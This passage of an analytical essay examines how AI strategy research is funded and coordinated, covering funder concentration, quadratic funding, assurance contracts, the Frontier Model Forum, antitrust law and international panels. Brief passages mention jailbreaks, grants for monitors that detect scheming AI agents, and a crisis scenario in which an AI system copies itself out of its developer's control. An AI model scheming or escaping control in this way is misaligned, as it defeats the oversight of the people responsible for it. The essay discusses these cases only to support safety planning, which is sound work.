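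Restrictions are also meant to prevent crowding out within the recipient's own budget, but they can fail when the recipient has plenty of unrestricted money. A team that already plans to spend 200,000 dollars on forecasting can use a 200,000-dollar forecasting grant to pay for that work and spend its own money elsewhere. Rethink Priorities had too little unrestricted money to do much of this.

Established recipients get more freedom. Coefficient Giving says it now wants its strongest grantees to have room to pursue their own priorities, and it has been encouraging them to submit bigger plans. For a new strategy team, the first year of open-ended work is therefore the hardest to fund.

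### Relying on one funder's judgement

A dominant funder has no comparable funder to free ride on, so it avoids the confusion that arises when ten organisations each wonder whether another will pay. It can also move quickly. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving also looks for founders for projects that nobody has proposed. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of its AI governance team asked for help hiring recruiters to search for these founders.

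Recipients depend on Coefficient Giving's opinions as well as its money. It stopped taking applications for projects on AI and forecasting on 7 February 2026. On 25 February, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of those projects than it had planned. That may have been the right decision, but a team that had built its plans around the fund would have had few other funders to turn to.

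Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy quickly became the field's main grantmaker after 2016, with $330 million in grants by 2023. (The August 2026 commitments alone exceeded that sum.) They write that this money let Open Philanthropy express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels, and that such preferences are hard to correct. Funders can't count the catastrophes they prevent, so they have to judge their strategy by indirect signs, and their choice of signs depends on the strategy.

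Funders' personal ties to AI companies are a further worry. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was leaving Open Philanthropy partly because people were confused about his role in its grants. He was no longer much involved in them, but he had once overseen them and was married to the president of a major AI company. Leaving was a good way to remove the doubt, but a team that wants to study whether AI companies should slow down would probably still be wise to have a second funder.

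Adding funders can lead to worse decisions if each acts alone. Suppose one proposed project would do 10 units of good and another would do 10 units of harm, and a funder judges each correctly 70 per cent of the time. On average, this funder achieves 4 units of good. If three such funders judge independently and any of them can start a project alone, the good project has a 97 per cent chance of being funded, but the harmful one has a 66 per cent chance, and the average falls to about 3.2 units. If the three share their opinions and follow the majority, the average rises to about 5.7.

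This favours arrangements in which funders make their own judgements but share their views. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has moved towards this with a panel of outside organisations that gives opinions on disputed grants. But to the extent that its members think alike, the panel will catch fewer mistakes than the calculation suggests.

Funding is coming from more sources. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving more than doubled the amount it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that has long been its main partner. More than 20 other philanthropists had asked about its AI governance recommendations. Manifund's figures imply that Longview Philanthropy and another grantmaker, Macroscopic, expected to give up to about $300 million combined in 2026. Coefficient Giving is preparing for many new donors, though it doesn't know how much they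 will give or when.

If these donors follow its advice, the field will have many sources of money that all follow one judgement. The donors can also draw on the same investigations, which are a kind of strategic analysis shared within a club. Forethought reports that Longview and Coefficient Giving have both evaluated and endorsed it, and that both recommend it to donors in their networks. A donor who hears about Forethought from both has two opinions, which are more informative if the two evaluators disagree about some other groups.

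New donors could add the most by evaluating projects themselves, including those from unfamiliar teams. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint, and its June advertisement quotes Muehlhauser's remark that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars in an account for another year. If a new donor paid for a study that Coefficient Giving was about to fund, Coefficient Giving might not spend the money it saved on another project for some time.

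### Quadratic funding

Donors can also pool their money by a fixed rule. In the original example, matching each dollar given with another would double what an organisation's money bought and raise total spending from 200,000 to 400,000 dollars. Reaching the best total of 2 million would take a match of nine dollars for every dollar given. But a sponsor can't know the right rate without knowing how many organisations value the study.

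Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed for public goods in general, gets the rate from the gifts themselves. If *n* donors give c₁ to cₙ, the project receives:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The sponsor pays the difference between F and the sum of the gifts. With ten gifts of 20,000 dollars each, the project receives 2 million dollars, of which 1.8 million is subsidy. A single gift of 200,000 dollars gets no subsidy, because it shows only that one donor wants the project.

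The rule leads even selfish donors to the right total. When ten donors have given equal amounts, another dollar from one of them brings the project ten more dollars. When total spending is 2 million dollars, another ten dollars of analysis is worth exactly one dollar to each donor, so none wants to give more or less. Each gives 20,000 dollars, as it might have without the rule, but the group gets ten times as much analysis.

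*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that governments make AI developers pay fees for cover against disasters too large to insure privately, and use the income to top up developers' gifts to safety research projects. Developers would have a reason to give, because successful research would lower their fees. Trout expects the projects to need little vetting, since developers could already tell from their fees which risks to reduce.

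Strategic analysis would need a different group of donors. AI companies would be unlikely to contribute to a study that might conclude they should slow down. Charities and foundations might contribute, but quadratic funding assumes that each donor counts only its own benefit. If ten charities each counted the benefit to all ten and treated the subsidy as free money, the rule would raise spending to 20 million dollars, ten times too much. Quadratic funding works best when donors consider only their own benefit and have no reason to fear the findings, which may not be true of many organisations in this field.

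Someone else must also pay for the subsidy. In the example with one large foundation, the rule would produce the best total of 3.3 million dollars, but the ten funders would give only about 790,000 of it, so the subsidy would have to be about 2.5 million. Donors could also cheat by splitting their gifts. One donor with 200,000 dollars could give it under ten names and collect 1.8 million in subsidy, which is why Trout wants safeguards against fraud and collusion.

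Supporters of open-source software have used quadratic funding for years, notably through the platform Gitcoin. Trout thinks the available studies fit the theory but wants more tests, and doesn't cite a trial in AI safety research. A small trial for strategy would be easy to run. A foundation could set aside 500,000 dollars, let a few dozen verified organisations divide small gifts among proposed studies, and see whether the organisations chose differently from its own grantmakers.

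### Pledges that bind only together

An assurance contract needs no subsidy. Each party promises to pay if enough others do, and otherwise keeps its money. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, and Manifund has let applicants set a minimum sum below which donors get their money back. So the field already uses a simple version, though mostly for grant applications rather than for groups of organisations buying a study together.

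The study described earlier costs 150,000 dollars and is worth 40,000 to each of ten organisations, so none will buy it alone. If a contract funds the study only when all ten agree to pay 15,000 dollars each, nobody can free ride. An organisation that refuses saves 15,000 dollars but loses a study worth 40,000, so it has good reason to sign if it expects the others to.

That also makes the contract fragile, because one slow committee can block it. If each organisation is 90 per cent likely to sign, there is only a 35 per cent chance that all ten will. Requiring six signatures at 25,000 dollars each raises the chance to almost 100 per cent on the same assumption. But an organisation that expects six others to sign can then get the study without paying, so it is less likely to sign.

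The economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested making signing more attractive by promising everyone who signs a small bonus, which the organiser pays only if the contract fails. If all ten signatures are required and the bonus is 500 dollars, an organisation that signs gains 25,000 dollars if the rest do too and 500 if they don't. One that refuses gets nothing either way. A foundation that didn't want to pay for a study could still promise the bonuses, at a cost of at most 4,500 dollars.

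A contract of this kind needs a product that the parties can describe in advance, so it would suit a survey of officials or a database of AI capabilities better than an open-ended search for considerations that everyone has missed. Offering one would also help show why nobody has bought a particular study. An organisation that turns down the bonus contract can't be hoping for a free copy, since its refusal cancels the study, so it probably doesn't think the study is worth 15,000 dollars.

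## Shared institutions of companies and governments

An assurance contract pays for a single study. Companies or governments that expect to need many studies can instead set up a permanent body and share its running costs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, runs a confidential channel for safety information and manages a research fund. A group of governments backs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence, and some of them also belong to a network of public institutes that test AI models. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI.

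| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who may read the results | Does it recommend action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's information sharing | Member companies | Member companies | Members only, so far | No, each member decides what to do |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and several philanthropists | The fund's managers, through calls for proposals | Anyone, where grantees publish | No, it pays for technical research |
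| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the UK, which provides the secretariat | Governments set the scope and the experts decide the content | Anyone | No |
| Network of institutes | Each government pays for its own institute | The institutes together | Members, with some results published | On how to test AI, not on policy |
| UN scientific panel | The UN provides the secretariat | The General Assembly sets the scope | Anyone | No |

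None of these bodies has the job of telling its readers which AI danger to put first.

### A club of AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum was founded in 2023, and its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board. It does not lobby. According to its *Membership* page, a new member has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models (roughly, the most capable general-purpose AI) at scale. This rules out charities and most universities.

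In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about flaws in AI models, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Flaws include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Threats include attempts to break into a company's systems, and harmful capabilities include helping somebody build a biological weapon. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of the information, all related to safety or security. A company may use the information to improve its tests or its internal safety policies, but not to plan a rival product.

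This information is a club good, since the Forum has so far shared it only among its six members. The Forum's issue briefs are public goods, since anyone can download them. The Forum restricts access because a public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, rather than to charge for it as a publisher would. Outsiders still benefit if the members' models become safer.

It is hard to tell how much members benefit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have shared all three kinds of information and that this has supported their safety work, but it gives no figures and describes no specific fix. The full agreement isn't public, and a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* couldn't find out how the Forum would enforce it, if at all. The commenter also saw an advantage in privacy, because a company's lawyers and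 press staff might let it show rivals research that they wouldn't let it publish.

Excluding outsiders doesn't stop members from free riding on one another. Suppose there are six members, and in each round each can share a finding that is worth 0.5 to each of the other five, but loses 1 by doing so. If all six share, each gains 2.5 and loses 1, for a net gain of 1.5. A member that withholds its finding while the others share gains the full 2.5. If the others would then expel it, sharing is the better choice when the chance of another round is always more than 40 per cent.

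Other members may not notice when a company finds a jailbreak and doesn't report it. But if another round is 90 per cent likely, a 7.4 per cent chance per round of being caught and expelled is enough to make sharing worthwhile. The Forum could work quite well with weak enforcement, provided members value their future access and would actually lose it if caught.

The channel mostly carries evidence about particular models rather than strategic analysis. But the Forum counts "model autonomy" among the capabilities of concern, so the exchange could include early evidence that AI is becoming able to do research by itself. Foundations and governments need that evidence to judge which danger will come first, but they are not part of the exchange. The Forum plans to bring in other frontier AI companies first and is exploring what it could share with governments.

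### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's research fund has just over $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when it announced that it was closing. The Forum, whose board represents AI companies, has managed the fund since then.

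In December 2025 the fund announced more than $5 million for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists them by title. They include monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, tests of whether AI helps people attack industrial control systems, and a system for detecting dangerous proteins. None of the projects appears to compare dangers or address how to divide money among them.

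The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, so someone who wanted to rank the dangers had no obvious call to answer. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the companies blocked such work. The Forum will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks, which makes a broad strategic study even less likely. The choice of topics also fits the interests of companies that gain from better tests and might be embarrassed by a study of their plans.

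### What competition law allows

Companies that want to do more together have to consider competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines US law, under which section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning regardless of their motives or benefits. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

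Felstead's analysis sorts joint work on AI safety roughly as follows:

| Joint work | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Testing one another's models, or sharing reports of safety incidents | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| Exchanging safety research that also reveals release dates or pricing plans | Risky, because it could help companies coordinate their products |
| A contract to pause development when a model fails a safety test | A considerable risk of being illegal *per se* |
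| A minimum price for safer models, to pay for safety research | Probably illegal *per se*, even if well meant |
| Pausing because a law requires it | Lawful |

A company can also pause by itself, because section 1 of the Sherman Act only covers agreements. As a middle option between pausing alone and signing a contract with each other, companies could each sign up separately with the same outside auditor and promise to pause if the auditor finds a dangerous capability in any company's model. Felstead thinks this could still look like a coordinated limit on output, but that an independent auditor using objective tests would give the companies a respectable argument that the scheme should be judged under the rule of reason.

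Felstead writes about safety research, so applying his analysis to strategy extends it. A joint study of which AI dangers are nearest seems fairly safe legally if it draws on published evidence. It would be riskier if each company contributed a forecast of its own next model, since that forecast is close to a product plan. The companies could also commission a study that recommends a slowdown, and each could decide for itself whether to follow it. The legal risk would be much greater if they agreed to follow it together. Competition law therefore allows much of the analysis but makes it harder for companies to act together on a slowdown, one of the most important conclusions the analysis could reach.

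Uncertainty can deter companies from lawful work too. Suppose a joint project is worth 2 million dollars to a company but carries a 1 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit over 100 million dollars of harm. US courts can triple the damages in antitrust cases, so the expected loss is 3 million dollars and the company stays out. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 limits liability to actual damages for companies that notify the government of a research joint venture. That would reduce the expected loss to 1 million dollars, and the company would join. The Act also requires courts to judge such ventures under the rule of reason, but it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

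In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies to slow the development of frontier AI. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that he also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits on the pace. Officials were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep out rivals. Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, and offered a meeting to any company with a concern.

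OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the companies needed no waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since made plans for a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

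Officials can only reassure companies so much, because private parties can sue too. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The suit may fail, since public statements of support for an idea aren't obviously an agreement. But it gives companies' lawyers a reason to be careful about any joint study that discusses the pace of development.

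### When chip makers pooled their research

No one has estimated how these bodies affect their members' own research, because they are too new and either too secretive or too small. The best available comparison is Sematech, a consortium that 14 American semiconductor companies formed in 1987 to improve the way they made chips. The US government paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year.

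In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared Sematech's members with other American chip companies to test two ideas about how it affected their research. If Sematech committed members to research that they would otherwise have left to others because the benefits spilled over to competitors, their total research spending should have risen. If it let them share work that each had been doing separately, their spending should have fallen. Irwin and Klenow estimated that members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, which they took as support for the second idea.

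The cut in members' spending was larger than Sematech's whole budget, so total spending fell by about $100 million a year even if every dollar of that budget came on top of what they reported spending. This may have been a good result. If three companies each spend $100 million on the same problem and then replace their projects with a joint one that costs $150 million, they save $150 million and still solve the problem.

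But if the three companies had been working on different problems and all moved to a joint project on just one of them, spending would fall by the same 150 million dollars and two problems would go unstudied. A company might also cut its effort because rivals in the consortium would now learn what it found, or because the government's money had crowded out its own. Spending figures can't distinguish a drop in duplication from a drop in effort. Telling them apart would require a list of the projects before and after, with some measure of what they achieved.

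The finding only partly applies to strategic analysis. Chip makers already had large research budgets, so they had a lot to cut. A government department with nobody working on AI strategy has no such work to cut when a shared report appears. Foundations and companies with their own analysts are more likely to cut back, because they might decide that an official body is already covering the subject.

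Duplication is also worth more in strategy than in manufacturing, where a company can measure whether a new process produces fewer faulty chips. In the earlier example of a grant that might do good or harm, a consortium that replaced three independent studies with one would save the cost of two studies but lose 0.84 units of value for each foundation that faced the choice. The saving could easily justify that loss, but the loss wouldn't appear in the accounts.

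### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

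The report assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates, and how well the available methods manage those risks. The writers have full discretion over its content, but it makes no policy recommendations. In Convergence Analysis's scheme for strategy research, the report does a good deal of mapping and some modelling, but leaves readers to combine actions into strategies and rank them.

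There doesn't seem to be a public figure for the report's cost. The UK government pays much of it and everybody can read the result, which fits Olson's pattern of a large member providing for the small ones. The UK may have thought the report worth the money for its own policy, or it may have valued the prestige of leading an international effort. Either motive can produce a public good, though a later government could lose interest in the prestige.

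The clearest documented use of the report is in the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for technical AI safety research that a large group of researchers published in 2025. The Singapore Consensus states that it builds on the report. This is a good example of a summary of evidence informing someone else's decision about priorities, but it is weaker evidence that the report persuades outsiders, because Bengio also helped organise the Singapore work. A finance ministry changing its budget after reading the report would be stronger evidence of that.

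Two shorter updates to the report followed in late 2025, because a yearly volume dates quickly. Frequent updates help governments that would otherwise have to follow the research themselves. A government with no specialists gets a competent survey for free, which may be the report's largest benefit, even if no single decision can be traced to it.

### A network of testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each member pays for its own staff, so the network needs little shared funding, but it depends on what each government allows its institute to do.

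Its main joint work has been to run the same tests in several countries and compare the results. An exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents in several languages for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. If two institutes get different scores from the same model, they can find out whether the cause is the language, the settings or how each one marks the answers. Once somebody has worked out such methods, sharing them takes little effort.

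In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States had renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names describe the measurement work fairly accurately. They also suggest that governments with different views of AI risk can more easily agree on how to measure a model than on what to do about the results.

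This helps strategic analysis indirectly, because an estimate of which danger comes first is more reliable if test results from different countries are comparable. But the network doesn't combine test results into an account of how AI might cause a catastrophe, or tell governments how to divide their budgets. Some of its members may do that work internally but not publish it, like the companies and foundations discussed earlier.

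### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel's main task is to write an annual report that sums up existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The founding resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it limits the panel's scope to non-military uses of AI.

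Restricting the panel to civilian AI leaves out an important part of the strategic question. Whether a race between armed forces would make governments accept less reliable AI is at least as relevant to the danger as anything in a civilian product. A reader who relied on the panel alone could get a careful account of the civilian risks and still not know whether to address them first.

The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Since the United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, its opposition matters more than the vote suggests. The panel's first report was due in July 2026 at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the consultation that drew the 1,534 submissions. That left the panel about five months, while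 a full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes several years.

### Summing up evidence without giving advice

The UN panel's mandate follows that of the IPCC, which aims to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an AI commission on this model, among other institutions. According to the paper, 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Government representatives review the key summary line by line with the scientists, and any change must be consistent with the full report.

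This procedure gives governments a text that they have all accepted, so they can debate what to do without first debating whether the planet is warming. It also protects the scientists, because they don't have to say which country should pay. The text can still include conditional statements, which can be nearly as useful as advice. In 2018, for example, the IPCC reported that global net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero around 2050 in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 degrees with little or no overshoot.

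The British government then asked its Climate Change Committee what the country's target should be. The committee recommended net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and Parliament made this target law in June 2019. A mandate that bars advice, like the IPCC's, works much better when another body has the job of giving it. In this case, the IPCC had supplied evidence that most countries accepted, and the committee turned it into a recommendation for Britain.

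Banning policy advice also has drawbacks. It doesn't keep politics out, because when facts clearly favour a policy, governments sometimes dispute them as if they were advice. In 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions, although the figures stayed in the full report. The groupings might have affected negotiations over which countries should do more.

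Another cost is repeated work. Suppose 30 governments read the same summary of AI dangers, and each spends 50,000 dollars of staff time deciding which danger to address first. Together they spend 1.5 million dollars. A shared ranking that cost 200,000 dollars would save them 1.3 million dollars if they all accepted it. They might not all accept it, since some care more about unemployment and others about military rivals. But a shared body could publish several rankings, each based on a stated goal, and let each government choose.

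The IPCC already does something like this for climate change. Its 2022 report on cutting emissions compared dozens of options, such as solar power and protecting forests, by how much each could cut emissions and at what cost. It can compare them without telling anyone which to choose because their effects can all be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI risks have no such common unit, and comparing AI-enabled coups with engineered pandemics requires judgements about probability and harm that experts dispute. Ho and colleagues also point out that a commission would have had little scientific research on the risks of advanced AI to summarise, and that without an established discipline, experts nominated by governments would be less protected from political pressure.

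They thought that less formal scientific panels might therefore serve better when AI is changing quickly. The International AI Safety Report is closer to that idea than the UN panel, because its experts don't need government negotiators to approve each sentence. As a result, though, governments have committed themselves to less. The American vote shows that even a promise not to prescribe policy may not win over a government that objects to the body itself.

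### A CERN for AI safety

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, also proposed an AI Safety Project. It would be modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. The project would hire leading researchers and give them large amounts of computing power and access to the best AI models. The group observed that safety might be underfunded because it is a public good, and saw the project as a way for many parties to contribute together.

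One of the two serious problems that Ho and colleagues raised themselves is that researchers need access to the best models to study them, but companies would be reluctant to grant it because a researcher might copy a model or learn how to rebuild it. They replied that some work needs less access. Outsiders can develop safety tests by sending a model questions, as an ordinary customer does. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need its internal parameters, but they can often use an older model that is less commercially sensitive.

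The other problem was that the project might hire safety researchers away from the companies that build AI, where they may learn more and have more influence. Part-time appointments in both places would help. The same worry applies to a shared institution for strategic analysis and to the largest funder's hiring.

Nobody has built the CERN-scale project that Ho and colleagues proposed. The national institutes took on part of its work, and the UK's institute grew out of a task force that Ho and colleagues described as still exploratory in 2023. The proposed project was for technical research, so even if it had fully succeeded, it would not have settled which of its findings mattered most.

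### A registry of plans for a crisis

A newer proposal asks organisations to share their decisions in advance. Mengesha, whose argument that robustness is underfunded appeared earlier, calls it a Scenario Response Registry. It would work like this:

1. An independent panel of experts, whose members rotate, writes a library of scenarios. In one, an AI system copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.
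2. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan for each relevant scenario. The plan states what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what money or staff it has set aside.
3. A public authority checks the plans against one another. It looks for gaps and overlaps and suggests changes.
4. The participants hold drills, and the panel revises the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

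The third step is strategic analysis that no participant could do alone. Suppose an AI company plans to shut down an escaped system once its cloud provider locates it. The provider plans to search its machines once a government agency orders it to, and the agency plans to give the order once the company reports the location. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but someone who read all three could quickly see that nobody would act.

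Mengesha thinks uncertainty about other people's responses is a large part of the problem. He cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know how much would be enough, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. A registry can't identify the danger point for AI, but it could at least show each participant what the others intend to do.

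A public authority would run the registry, so taxpayers would presumably pay for it. Anyone might be able to read the scenarios, while only the authority and the relevant participants could read the plans. To encourage useful filings, governments could give organisations with good plans better access to public computing power or contracts. They could also require a bond, which an organisation would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond would have to be larger than the organisation's expected loss from acting. A company that expects to lose 50 million dollars by shutting down a system has little reason to do so to save a bond of 20 million.

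A bond also gives companies a reason to choose triggers that will never be met. Mengesha proposes regular scoring of the plans, which would help if the scorers could recognise an empty promise. He also warns that organisations might file plans they can't carry out or treat filing as a substitute for preparation, and that companies might persuade the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. He would start with a few scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, perhaps in one country or industry.

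Competition law is another difficulty. If rival AI companies voluntarily show one another the conditions under which they would pause, a plaintiff could call the exchange an agreement to restrict output. By Felstead's analysis, a company would be legally safe if it paused because a law required it to, so a compulsory registry might carry less legal risk than a voluntary one if the law also obliged companies to carry out their plans. Alternatively, only the authority could read the plans. Rivals would then know less about one another, but the authority could still tell companies if their plans were incompatible, or publish how many companies would shut down an escaped system within a day.
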